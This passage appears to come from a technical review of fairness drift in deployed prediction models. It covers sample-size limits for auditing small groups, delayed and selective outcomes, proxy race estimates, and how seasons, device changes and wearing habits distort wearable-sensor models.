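A decline half as large takes roughly four times as long to detect, so a mild decline does more harm before detection than a steep one. These figures are for a single test planned in advance. Monthly monitoring requires the sequential methods described earlier, and usually more cases.

Comparing the group with everyone else takes longer still, because both rates are uncertain. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula that for these targets becomes

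people needed = 7.85 × (V₁ / share₁ + V₂ / share₂) / (gap − tolerated gap)²

where each group's V is its true-positive rate × (1 − true-positive rate) / P(Y). With rates of 80% and 70%, an outcome rate of 10% in both groups and no tolerated gap, the hospital needs about 34,300 patients, or 17 months of data. The small group accounts for 96% of the sum in the first bracket, so more data on everyone else would hardly help. If the outcome affected 1% of patients instead of 10%, the wait would be about 14 years.

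False alarms are much easier to track. The group has 90 patients a month without the outcome, and detecting a rise in its false-positive rate from 10% to 20% takes only about 86 such patients. A monitor could therefore detect within a month that the model was raising too many false alarms, but take more than a year to detect that it was missing patients with the outcome.

A large database can still have too few cases from a small group, as with women with pneumonia in the veterans' study. In Roy and colleagues' KAISEN benchmark, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap required roughly 8,000 people in a group. None of the 78 patient groups was that large, and the median group had 308.

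Short monitoring windows may contain no informative cases. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) give the probability of such an empty window as (1 − p)^W, where p is the share of informative cases and W is the number of people in the window. If p is 0.5%, a window of 500 patients has an 8% chance of being empty. Some software then reports a rate of zero, which looks like a severe failure. Empty windows are much more common when cases arrive in clusters, as in an outbreak. In one of their simulations, the formula predicted that fewer than 1% of windows would be empty, but clustering raised the share to 58%.

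### Why small samples exaggerate gaps

Chance makes small gaps look larger when an auditor ignores which group has the higher rate, and the effect is large in a small group. Suppose the true-positive rate is 80% both in the small group and among everyone else. A monthly dashboard that reports only the size of the gap would show an average of about 10 points, even though the true gap is zero. With a year of data in each estimate, the average would still be about 3 points.

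Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the problem also affects summaries of many groups, such as the difference between the best-served and worst-served group. For the variance of performance between groups, they give the exact relation:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

An auditor can correct for sampling noise by subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance from the measured disparity between groups. Bootstrapping, which calculates a margin of error by repeatedly resampling the data, adds more noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract a second correction from each resampled result. In a widely used set of US income records, the usual measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but these were no longer significant after the correction. Without it, a developer might try to fix a gap that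 may not exist by adding a fairness constraint that makes the model less useful for everyone.

With only two groups, the simplest protection is to report the gap with its sign. Ferrara warns that when groups differ in size, a fixed alarm threshold produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), which forms part of Ferrara's thesis, calculates the smallest disparity that could be statistically significant in a group of a given size. Publishing that figure next to each result would let readers distinguish the absence of a gap from a group too small to reveal one.

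### Comparing an updated model with its predecessor

The same exaggeration explains the earlier example from Ceross and Zhu, in which updating a model widened a gap by 5 points but the estimated increase averaged only 3.05. With 500 people with the outcome in one group and 2,000 in the other, chance makes the frozen model's gap of zero look like 1.99 points on average. It adds only 0.04 points to the updated model's gap, because chance rarely reverses the sign of a gap that large. The estimated increase therefore averages 5.04 minus 1.99, or 3.05 points. With 25 and 100 people, the estimated increase would average 0.86 points.

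Averaging over ten periods makes the results less variable, but they still center on the wrong value. In 2,000 simulated audits of the larger groups, a standard 95% interval contained the true value only 12% of the time. Yet 58% of the audits correctly reported an increase and none reported a reduction, so an audit can identify the direction of a change even when its estimate of the size is badly wrong.

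The method of calculating the interval also matters. The percentile method takes the middle 95% of the results from resampled data. The basic method flips this interval around the estimate, so one that extended 3 points below and 1 point above would extend 1 below and 3 above. In the audits described in the previous section, switching from the percentile method to the basic method produced more correct conclusions but also more false ones, and the share of conclusions that were false rose from 3.7% to 10.3%. Ceross and Zhu also tried a very cautious method in three simulated settings. Its intervals always contained the true value, but they were so wide that none of the 6,000 audits reached a conclusion.

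### Outcomes that arrive late

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that it takes 30 to 180 days to confirm whether a payment was fraudulent and 12 to 36 months to learn whether a consumer loan was repaid. If the delay is the same for everyone, it adds to the time needed to detect a change, so with a six-month delay the hospital would need 20 months instead of 14.

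Delays can also differ between groups. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) suggests, but doesn't prove, that the group with the worst combination of rarity and delay would then limit learning.

The first outcomes to arrive may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 60 out of 100 patients with a disease have a severe form, which the model detects 90% of the time, and 40 have a mild form, which it detects 65% of the time. The true-positive rate is 80%. If doctors diagnose severe cases within a month and mild ones after a year, the rate measured on recent data will always be 90%. If doctors diagnose one group faster than another, the delay could create a false gap between the groups' measured true-positive rates or hide a real one.

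Prati and de Faria fill in pending outcomes with the model's own probabilities, so a patient with a 30% predicted risk counts as 0.3 of a case until the result arrives. On some real data sets, this recovered the true-positive rate but only partly corrected precision. The method relies on the model being well calibrated, which may no longer be true after drift.

### Outcomes that depend on the model's decisions

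A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the gap in true-positive rates between groups is therefore always zero when measured only on approved applicants. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay, and the lender approves 80 of them in group A and 60 in group B. The true-positive rates are 80% and 60%, but the lender can count only the good borrowers it approved, so both rates appear to be 100%.

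Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, a practice that *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls "reject inference". In the example, suppose the predictions are right for group A but recognise only 15 of the 40 good borrowers whom the bank rejected in group B. The bank will then calculate group B's true-positive rate as 60 out of 75, or 80%, and conclude that there is no gap. The predictor is quite likely to underestimate group B, since the bank trained it on the people it approved.

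Treatment that prevents a predicted outcome can distort monitoring as well as retraining. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of an early-warning system for septic shock. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups would go into shock without extra treatment, and the model flags 80 of them in each group. Prompt treatment prevents shock in 40 of the flagged patients in group A but only 10 in group B. The records then contain 60 cases of shock in group A, 40 of them flagged, and 90 in group B, 70 of them flagged. The true-positive rate appears to be 67% in group A and 78% in group B, so the model seems to perform worse for group A, which received better care.

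The paper proposes checking predictions only among patients with similar characteristics who received standard care. This works under certain assumptions about how clinicians choose whom to treat, but the hospital may be unable to verify them.

### Groups that nobody recorded

US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, except for mortgages. Other organisations can ask but get few answers. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, report that LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of about 6% of its US members, who volunteered it in a survey. When the company tried to correct for this self-selection, it got the direction of bias right but couldn't reliably estimate its size.

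The usual substitute in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability of each race from a person's surname and address. Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70% are White, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are 0.3 × 3 to 0.7, which gives a probability of 56%.

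Estimating a gap between groups from these probabilities requires an assumption about the people they describe. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants with a 20% and an 80% probability of being Black, and approves 74% of the first set and 56% of the second.

| Method | Estimated gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| Give each person the most likely race | 18 points |
| Count each person partly in both groups, according to the probabilities | 11 points |
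| Fit a straight line to approval against probability | 30 points |

The third answer is right if surname and address have no link with approval among people of the same race. Approval is then 80% for White applicants and 50% for Black applicants, and the first method understates the gap because it mislabels a fifth of the people in each of its groups. The second answer is right if race has no link with approval among people with the same surname and address. The approval data can't show which assumption holds. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that estimated race generally determines only a range of possible gaps. In the paper's own data on car insurance in North Carolina, using estimated race could shrink or inflate the measured disparities.

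Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, favour the third method. They cite a study of small-business loans in which the second method gave a gap of 1.4 points with BISG and 2.3 points with probabilities based on photographs. They also recommend using surnames alone, since address may affect approval directly, for example because neighbourhoods differ in income. This makes the estimate less precise, which is a serious drawback for a small group. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) recommends recalculating the gap under several assumptions about the accuracy of the probabilities, and warns that small groups may need a wide range.

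Estimated race is even harder to use for tracking change. LinkedIn's version relies on tables from the 2010 census, so as people move, the estimates may become less accurate, and the measured gap may change even if the true gap doesn't.

LinkedIn's system shows that a company can take these measurements without keeping a permanent file of people's estimated race. One team holds the race probabilities and another holds the model's scores. They exchange encrypted data, decrypt only the totals and delete the individual estimates afterwards. The company also sets a minimum population size for each measurement, which protects privacy but may exclude the groups that are hardest to monitor.

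### Estimates made without new outcomes

A developer can estimate current performance by reweighting old records with known outcomes so that their inputs match the new ones. In the earlier nursing-home example, this would show that the error rate for women had risen, without any new outcomes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods usually assume that the relation between inputs and outcome hasn't changed.

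Monitors that don't use outcomes can therefore give an early warning of harm from covariate shift but not from concept drift, such as the young women's pay rises. Solozobov tested four such monitors on a data set of 1.37 million loans. When the test changed only the outcomes, none of the monitors responded at all. An organisation using such monitors should not treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the model is still fair.

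### Pooling periods

Combining several months of data gives more cases but mixes old performance with new. If the true-positive rate falls to 70% halfway through a 14-month window, the average over the window is about 75%, and the test's chance of detecting the fall drops from 80% to about one in three.

Prati and de Faria also consider giving older cases less weight. If each new case reduces the weight of earlier ones by 2%, the estimate is as precise as a simple average of 99 cases and reacts more quickly to recent changes. That precision assumes that successive cases are independent. On one real data set, neighbouring errors were so similar that the variance was nine times as high as it would have been with independent cases. Several patients from the same outbreak may likewise give a hospital less information than the same number of unrelated patients.

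### Borrowing from other groups

An auditor can also combine a small group's results with those of similar groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) models performance across combinations of characteristics, such as age and sex, and reports reliable estimates even for groups of fewer than 25 people.

Borrowing data from other groups distorts the estimates for groups that really are different. Suppose the model flags five out of ten cases in one group, while the average rate across groups is 80%. If true rates typically vary between groups by about 5 points, a standard method gives the group's own data a weight of only 14% and estimates its rate at 76%. That is reasonable if the low figure was due to chance, but if the true rate is 50%, the estimate hides most of the problem. After a year with the same results, the estimate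 would still be about 60%. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), which deals with educational tests, reduces this distortion by adjusting how much it borrows, but this makes its estimates less precise.

Borrowing therefore works better for deciding which groups to investigate than for declaring a group safe. The auditor should report the group's own figure as well.

### Checking more records

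If outcomes are missing, staff can find some of them by testing patients or reading their notes. Choosing records at random avoids distortion from the model's own decisions, but it leaves fewer cases. If the hospital checks a random fifth of its patients, the small group yields two informative cases a month, and the wait to detect a change grows from 14 months to almost six years.

The hospital could instead check proportionally more people from the small group. For the comparison in the first example, the formula by Singh and colleagues shows that about 5,800 checks would be enough if just over half came from that group, compared with 34,300 in the natural proportions. But this would need about 3,100 people from the group, which has only 100 patients a month, so it would take about 31 months even if the hospital checked every one of them.

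Predictions can make each check more informative. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a method that, in its simplest form, calculates

estimate = average prediction for unchecked records + average error on checked records

Suppose a predictor predicts a disease rate of 12% among unchecked records. Among checked records, it predicts 13%, but the true rate is 15%. Adding this 2-point difference to the 12% gives an estimate of 14%. This correction removes the predictor's errors on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is biased.

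*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) uses a related method to measure gaps between groups. In two medical audits, the method cut the variance by about half, which is equivalent to checking twice as many records. The method requires the checked and unchecked records to come from the same population, so last year's checks may not be valid after drift. Checking a discharge summary can take up to 10 minutes, so finding 137 cases among 1,370 patients could take about 230 hours.

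### Stating a margin in advance

Before looking at the data, a hospital should decide the smallest gap or change that would matter. Ceross and Zhu used a margin of half a point and allowed four conclusions: the gap has grown, it has shrunk, any change is within the margin, or the result is inconclusive.

If the hospital tolerates a gap of 5 points, showing that a true gap of 10 points exceeds this limit takes four times as many patients as showing that it exceeds zero, so the wait grows from 17 months to almost six years. A monthly alarm would be nearly useless for the small group. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a commercial monitor that raises an alert when the confidence interval for the latest data falls outside an allowed range. In the hospital example, one month's interval extends about 25 points either side of the estimate, so the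 measured gap would have to exceed 30 points for the whole interval to lie beyond the 5-point limit.

The hospital must also decide what to do if the result is inconclusive. Most tests treat a model as fair until there is evidence that it isn't, which favours leaving it alone when a group is small. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors might reverse this and require evidence that the model is fair. By their formula, if the true-positive rates are equal, it would take about 53 months to show that the small group's rate is no more than 5 points lower. Under either rule, the hospital would base its treatment of this group on a presumption for years before it had enough data to test it.

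## Sensor data that change with season, device and user behaviour

A smartwatch can take thousands of readings from one person in a day, but that person may fill in a depression questionnaire only once a week. The frequent readings make changes in the data easy to detect. Telling whether the model has become less accurate for anyone is harder, because that requires outcomes, such as questionnaire answers. Sensor data also raise the question, less common with hospital records, of whether the person has changed or only the measurement.

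If a fitness tracker's daily count falls from 8,000 steps to 6,000, its owner may be walking less or may have started carrying it in a bag. A model that estimates depression from activity should react to less walking but not to the bag. A steady count can also hide a real change in behaviour. A tracker that misses a tenth of all steps records 7,200 when its owner takes 8,000. If the owner then drops to 7,200 steps a day and switches to a new tracker that counts every step, the record will show no change.

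### Remove the change or learn from it

Developers can treat a changed reading as an error and remove it before it reaches the model. This requires no new outcome data and is clearly right for a fault such as a sensor that reads too low, but it can also remove signs of illness. Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba (2026), in *From Biosignals to Bedside*, warn that simple filters may reject atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, as corrupted data. In an invented example, 100 patients have atrial fibrillation, a filter discards the recordings of 30, and the model detects 63 of the other 70. The true-positive rate on the remaining recordings is 90%, but only 63% of all the patients get a warning. If the filter discards more recordings from one group than from another, comparing the groups on the remaining recordings can hide a difference in the share of patients who get a warning.

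Normal bodily changes pose a similar problem. AlSaad, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Women's Health Wearables*, note that heart rate and heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats) vary with the menstrual cycle. Software that removes this pattern discards information about women's health, while a stress detector that mistakes it for stress could give false alarms every month. Infection, medication and hot weather can affect some of the same signals.

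The alternative is to retrain the model on the uncorrected readings. This avoids having to work out what caused the change and lets the model learn real shifts in behaviour, but the model will also learn faults. If a software update makes watches undercount steps, a retrained model will adapt to the low counts and then overestimate activity once the supplier fixes the fault. It makes more sense to correct measurement errors and learn from real changes. Telling the two apart usually takes a second measurement of the same thing, such as a medical heart monitor worn alongside the watch.

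### Winter and summer

Winter can change both what people do and how well sensors measure it. Short days and icy pavements can keep people indoors, which lowers step counts and distance travelled. Cold also narrows the blood vessels in the skin. Many watches infer the pulse by shining light into the skin and measuring what returns, so reduced blood flow weakens the signal. Oloko-Oba and colleagues note that small changes in the sensor's position, its pressure on the skin or the surrounding light can distort heart-rate and blood-oxygen readings. Seasonal differences in sleeves and sunlight can cause such changes.

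The outcome can also be seasonal, since some people become depressed mainly in winter. Subtracting a seasonal average from everyone's step count would correct for the weather, but it could also remove part of the signal that identifies these people.

A seasonal change can affect groups differently. Suppose a model flags anyone who averages fewer than 5,000 steps a day. In summer, it wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in every age group. In winter, it wrongly flags 15% of healthy younger people and 30% of healthy older people, who walk less because they are more worried about falling on ice. The gap in false-positive rates is zero in summer and 15 percentage points in winter, so an annual average would understate the winter gap by about half.

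The size of such gaps is largely unknown, because many sensor studies end before the season changes. A model fitted to their data may not be used on data from another season until after release. For *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected phone and wristband data from students over four years, but only during the ten-week spring term, to keep the season constant. Two studies of phone data and mental health, described below, followed people for 10 and 16 weeks.

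### Changing the device

A step count passes through several stages before it reaches a model, and a change at any of them can alter the count. The sensor measures movement many times a second, the device's built-in software (firmware) processes the measurements, the supplier's algorithm converts them into steps, and an app stores or exports the total. AlSaad and colleagues list firmware version, the device's position on the body, skin tone and body build among the factors that affect how to interpret a reading.

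*In Shift and In Variance* (Khaked, Oishi and colleagues, 2025) measured how models perform on a device they were not trained on. Sixteen people wore five motion sensors at once, three on the right wrist and two on the left, while they walked on a treadmill and made a salad. Two were Empatica wristbands, which took 64 readings a second, and three were Bluesense research devices, which took 100. The researchers trained three kinds of neural network to recognise walking from one sensor's data on 15 people, then tested them on the remaining person, using either the same sensor or a different one. All the sensors recorded the same movements, so any difference in the results came from the device or how the person wore it.

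The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and the true-positive rate and have a maximum of 1. The networks scored about 0.86 with matching sensors.

| Training sensor | Test sensor | Average fall in F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesense | Empatica, same wrist | 0.35 |
| Empatica | Bluesense, same wrist | 0.17 |
| Bluesense | Bluesense, other wrist | 0.45 |
| Empatica | Empatica, other wrist | 0.12 |

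The direction of the switch mattered, probably because of the sampling rates. Software can reduce 100 readings a second to 64, but it can't restore detail that a slower device never recorded. A network trained on the faster device may rely on that detail. Khaked and colleagues call switching devices the most damaging change they tested, although the largest single fall came from moving a Bluesense sensor to the other wrist.

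They also measured how far each change shifted the data, and recommend using this measure to predict how much accuracy a model will lose. It predicted the loss fairly well for changes of wrist, but when the device changed, the switch that shifted the data less caused the larger fall in accuracy. Developers therefore have to test the model itself on the new device. Deho and colleagues similarly found that the amount of drift was a poor guide to unfairness.

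### Software that rewrites the past

Updates can alter old data as well as new. In a post for Beiwe, a platform for collecting phone data for research, Onnela compared two exports of one person's heart rate variability from an Apple Watch, made on 5 September 2020 and 15 April 2021. Both covered the same 640 days, so they should have been identical. The averages were similar, at 52 and 55 milliseconds, but the variance was 1,240 in the first export and 572 in the second. The correlation between their daily values was only 0.67.

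A difference like this could change a model's output even though the wearer's heart activity was the same in both exports. If the daily values followed a normal distribution, a rule that flagged days more than 35 milliseconds from the average would flag about 32% of days in the first export and 14% in the second.

Onnela attributes the difference to suppliers changing their algorithms over time. The comparison doesn't show which algorithm changed, and the separate app that exported the data could have contributed. It also covers only one person. Even so, it shows that a developer who downloads last year's data again may get a different baseline. Onnela recommends collecting raw sensor data, which researchers can process the same way for everyone, but many commercial wearables don't provide them.

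### Who owns which device

A new device can create a gap between groups if one group adopts it sooner. *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* (Yfantidou, Sermpezis and colleagues, 2023) examines MyHeart Counts, a US heart-health study in which people used their own phones and watches. Among participants who shared activity data, 46% of men had at least one reading from a watch, compared with 28% of women. Women also tended to have older and cheaper phones. Phones can miss steps that a watch would count, because people put their phones down.

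Suppose that phones miss 20% of steps, watches miss none, and men and women both walk 8,000 steps a day. With watch use at 46% among men and 28% among women, the average recorded count would be 7,136 for men and 6,848 for women, a gap of 288 steps. If watch use rose to 70% among men and 40% among women, the gap would grow to 480 steps, even if everyone walked as much as before. If everyone had a watch, the gap would disappear. A model that received these counts without the device type would treat the gap as a difference in behaviour.

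### Changing how people wear and use it

People also wear the same device in different ways. In a second test, Khaked and colleagues used existing data on 33 activities, recorded once with sensors attached by researchers and once with sensors that participants put on themselves, sometimes further up the arm or upside down. Networks scored 0.76 to 0.78 when trained and tested on researcher-placed sensors, but only 0.44 to 0.55 when trained on self-placed sensors and tested on researcher-placed ones. The worst results came from training on researcher-placed sensors and testing on self-placed ones, as happens when a company develops a model in a laboratory and then sells it. Networks did better on self-placed sensors if they had been trained on self-placed data as well, so training data should include the different ways people wear a device.

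Small differences in behaviour can matter as much as the device. In the treadmill test, three people held the handrails, which kept their arms still. In one comparison between wrists, their scores were only about 0.4. Two of the three were over 70, and only three of all 16 participants were that old. The sample is far too small to estimate a gap in accuracy between age groups, but it suggests how one could arise. If more older users began holding a rail or pushing a walking frame in icy weather, a model that is not updated could become less accurate for them but not for everyone else.

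### Four springs of student data

GLOBEM shows how hard it is to separate these causes. It covers 497 undergraduates who took part between 2018 and 2021 at a US university, some of them more than once. An app recorded their location, calls, phone use and nearby Bluetooth devices, and a Fitbit wristband recorded steps and sleep. The students also answered questionnaires about depression and anxiety.

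Daily step counts in 2020 and 2021 were nearly half those of the first two years. The COVID-19 lockdown began just before the 2020 round, so people probably did walk much less. But the researchers also replaced the Fitbit Flex 2 with the Inspire 2 that year. They compared the two devices and found no significant difference in accuracy, but they don't say how many people they tested or how large a difference they could have detected.

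In 2021, distance travelled, as measured by phones, had returned almost to its earlier level, but wristband step counts were still much lower. Xu and colleagues suggest that students were travelling by means other than walking, but a new wristband that counted fewer steps would produce the same pattern. Such a change could explain part of the fall, but probably not most of it, because a device that missed nearly half of all steps would have stood out in the comparison.

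The relation between behaviour and mental health also changed. Students who used their phones more in the morning tended to report more symptoms before the pandemic but fewer afterwards, perhaps because they had begun to do more everyday activities on their phones. This looks like concept drift, which correcting the sensor would not fix.

Xu and colleagues tested 18 methods for detecting at least mild symptoms of depression. The table shows balanced accuracy for two of them (chance is 50%). The rule-based method searches for combinations of behaviour linked to depression. Reorder is a neural network that also learns to put shuffled days of data back in order.

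| Test | Rule-based method | Reorder |
|---|---|---|
| Later weeks of the same year, same students | 69.1% | 62.6% |
| A year left out of training | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Across the start of the pandemic | 51.9% | 52.5% |
| Same students, different year | 49.4% | 57.3% |

The method that did best within a single year was no better than chance when the same students returned in another year, possibly because it had partly learned to recognise individuals. In a separate test, a simple model given 50 days of data per participant picked the right record out of 705 about 46% of the time. A model that recognises a student can keep predicting that student's usual result for the rest of the term, but this stops working when the student's habits or mental health change.

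The links between behaviour and depression are also weak to begin with. Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed GLOBEM in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* and found a correlation of 0.126 between depression and irregular bedtimes, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A modest change in device or routine could easily obscure a correlation that small.

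GLOBEM provides little evidence about gaps between groups of students. The published tests compare methods rather than groups, and the four rounds had only 5, 6, 3 and 4 participants who gave their race as Black alone. Xu and colleagues also point out that people with severe depression may stop charging their phones or answering questionnaires. The data may therefore be missing the students who are most important to identify.

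### Groups that sensor models serve worse

Researchers have rarely checked sensor models for unfairness. *(Un)fair devices* (Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023), a review since updated to 2025, searched a leading journal on mobile and wearable computing and found that no more than 10% of papers reported a fairness assessment in any year since 2018. Researchers who have checked have found serious problems. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen with light, are less accurate for people with darker skin, and this delayed the recognition of low oxygen in Black and Hispanic patients during the COVID-19 pandemic.

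In *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) studied 650 Americans whose phones recorded location, screen use and sleep for 16 weeks. Their model was meant to identify people with clinically significant depression. It ranked a depressed participant above a healthier one 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure was 46% among people whose families earned under $20,000 a year and 45% among uninsured people.

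In comparisons between groups, the model ranked depressed people with jobs above healthier people without jobs or in other situations only 43% of the time. It ranked healthier unemployed people below depressed people from other groups only 38% of the time. It seems to have partly treated the daily routine of someone without a job as a sign of depression. If it flagged everyone above a fixed score, it would tend to miss depressed workers and falsely flag healthy unemployed people.

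Adler and colleagues state that they did not consider reliability over time, but their results suggest how drift could cause errors. When someone loses a job, their movements and phone use may change immediately, and the model would probably raise their risk score whether or not they became depressed. Mass layoffs could raise the scores of thousands of users in this way in the same month.

Bias mitigation was more successful in *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms* (Park, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2022), a study of 55 people (21 women and 34 men). The study used ten weeks of call records to predict whether someone's mental health was above or below the middle of the sample. The most accurate model had a gap of 15.85 percentage points in accuracy between men and women. A single change to the data cut this gap to 1.66 points.

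The change replaces each person's raw value with their rank within their own gender. Suppose a woman who makes ten calls a day is at the 80th percentile among women, and a man who makes six is at the 80th percentile among men. The model then receives the same value for both. Developers can also move the values only part of the way towards each other.

This result needs testing on more people, since one extra correct prediction changes accuracy among 21 women by almost 5 points. It also comes from a single period. If the developer keeps the original rankings and women later start making more calls, the model will rank too many of them as frequent callers. Recalculating the rankings every month would prevent this, but would also hide a real change that affected all women equally, such as every woman becoming isolated and making half as many calls.

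Bias mitigation does not always work on sensor data. In *On the Bias, Fairness, and Bias Mitigation*, Odonga, Esper and colleagues (2025) examined models that use wearable motion sensors to detect freezing of gait, a symptom of Parkinson's disease in which people suddenly can't step forward. The models were biased by age, sex and disease duration. Standard mitigation methods were inadequate and sometimes made the bias worse. Training first on data from other sites or on everyday activities helped slightly, raising the ratio of the groups' selection rates (where 1 means equal rates) by an average of 0.027 and 0.039 respectively.

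### When personalisation makes bias worse

Personalisation can increase bias, even though it seems a natural remedy for differences between users. Yfantidou and colleagues used MyHeart Counts data to train a neural network that predicted each person's steps for the next day from the previous 48 hours, so that an app could set a suitable goal. The data were already seriously imbalanced, with about one woman for every five men and lower average activity among people with diabetes than among those without it.

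The researchers first trained one network on everybody, then retrained only its last layer separately for each group, such as people with and without diabetes. This "personalised" version was specific to a group rather than an individual. For every characteristic except, marginally, race, it was more biased than at least one of the two general models they compared it with. It brought no significant gain in performance.

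In the most extreme case, the personalised model gave people with diabetes only low activity goals, even if they were already very active, so its true-positive rate for active people with diabetes was zero. It had learned that the group was less active on average and applied this to everyone in it. If low goals discourage people from exercising, the next round of data will show even less activity, and retraining will strengthen the pattern.

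A model adjusted to each person's data would avoid this mistake, because an active person's records would contain high step counts. However, it would need enough data from each person, and a new user has none. Many systems would fall back on a group average for new users, which would reintroduce the original problem for them.

### What is known about gaps over time

None of these sensor studies tracked gaps between groups as season, device or behaviour changed. The diabetes study by Bilionis and colleagues probably comes closest, but its successive batches contained different children, so it can't show whether a model became less accurate for the same children over time.

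The case for expecting fairness drift in sensor models therefore combines three separate findings. MyHeart Counts shows that groups use different devices, the treadmill tests show that changing devices can sharply reduce accuracy, and GLOBEM shows that models can fail from one year to the next. Together, these findings make it likely that some updates and seasons harm one group more than another. They don't show how often this happens or how large the gaps become, and some changes could narrow a gap. The maintenance described below is sensible engineering, but no study has shown that the full maintenance routine keeps a sensor model fair.

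### Recording versions and testing devices together

The first step is to store the device model, firmware version, app version and wearing position with every reading. Without them, nobody can tell whether a sudden change began with a software update. Staff should also keep a copy of each download, since the Apple Watch example shows that the same history can differ when downloaded again later.

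Before switching to a new device, the organisation should have people wear the old and new devices together for several days. This reveals measurement differences directly, because both devices record the same activity. The test should include people from each group that the model serves, and cover conditions such as cold weather and exercise. It should compare the model's predictions as well as the readings, because two devices can report similar averages but differ in details the model relies on.

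Finding no significant difference between two devices is weak evidence that they agree if few people took part. Suppose the difference between two step counters varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1,000 steps. With ten people, the 95% margin of error for the average difference is about 715 steps, so the study could miss a difference of a tenth of a typical daily count. With 100 people, the margin is about 200 steps. The organisation should recruit enough people to rule out any difference larger than it can accept.

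If the new device reads higher or lower by a fixed amount, staff can convert its readings to the old scale. If it records less detail, as in the treadmill tests, conversion won't be enough and the model will need retraining on data from the new device.

### Comparing with the same season last year

A monitor that compares January with July will raise an alarm every winter. Comparing January with the previous January shows whether a gap is new or recurs every winter, as in this invented example of true-positive rates.

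| | July | Last January | This January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 84% | 80% | 80% |
| Group B | 81% | 71% | 66% |
| Gap | 3 points | 9 points | 14 points |

The gap is 11 points wider than in July, but only 5 of those points are new. Staff should look for a recent cause of those 5, such as a firmware update. They should also address the other 6, because a gap that returns every winter still harms group B. This part of the gap is predictable and so easier to prepare for. The organisation could collect more winter data from group B or use a separate winter model.

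Sensor data also vary within the week. In GLOBEM, students travelled further but took fewer steps at weekends, so a monitor should compare a Saturday with other Saturdays. A detector such as CUSUM can do this if its baseline is the usual gap for the time of year.

This method needs at least a year of data, and a single earlier winter may have been unusual. It also fails if the devices or users have changed since then. In spring 2020, a comparison with spring 2019 would have mixed the effects of the pandemic with those of the new Fitbit. Running some old devices alongside the new ones for a full year would help to separate these effects.

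### Recalibrating for each person

Some differences between people are stable, so a model can compare each person with their own usual behaviour. GLOBEM includes a version of every measurement adjusted in this way:

adjusted reading = (reading − person's median) / (person's 95th percentile − person's 5th percentile)

Step counts can be adjusted for each person by subtracting their median and dividing by the width of their usual range. A day with 5,000 steps becomes −0.3 for someone whose median is 8,000 and whose counts usually range from 3,000 to 13,000. A day with 2,800 steps gets the same value for someone with a median of 4,000 and a usual range of 2,000 to 6,000. This adjustment made the four years of GLOBEM data more alike, but a simple model could still tell them apart.

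If software recalculates the baseline as the median of the latest 30 days, it will adapt quickly to a new device, but it will also treat a depressed person's low activity as normal after about a month. A fixed baseline keeps the decline visible but becomes outdated when the device changes. A reasonable compromise is to keep the baseline fixed and reset it only after a known device change, using measurements from both devices where possible.

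Other models need a reference measurement to recalibrate. Ha, Shiromizu and colleagues (2026), in *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring*, built a ring that estimates blood pressure by passing a small electric current through the finger. They trained separate models for each of 91 healthy people, then retested five people 3 to 12 months later. One type of neural network had a typical error of 4.5 mm Hg in the original sessions. Without recalibration, its error was 11.1 mm Hg on the third day of retesting, although the two figures cover different numbers of people.

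Over five days of retesting without recalibration, the error of a simple linear model rose from 12.3 to 33.5 mm Hg, while that of a more complex network rose only from 12.2 to 13.4 mm Hg. On the third day, the complex network's error without recalibration was 10.6 mm Hg, lower than the linear model's 17.3 mm Hg after recalibration with the previous day's data. Choosing a model that is less affected by change may therefore reduce error more than frequent recalibration does.

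These figures are averages over the five people, so they don't show whether some lost more accuracy than others. In the original sessions, the average error for each person ranged from 2.5 to 16.6 mm Hg with the more complex network, and from 4.8 to 56.8 mm Hg with another type of network. The ring could therefore be useless for some people even when the overall average looks acceptable. Everyone in the study was healthy and most were young, so it provides little evidence of how well the ring would work for older people or those with high blood pressure.

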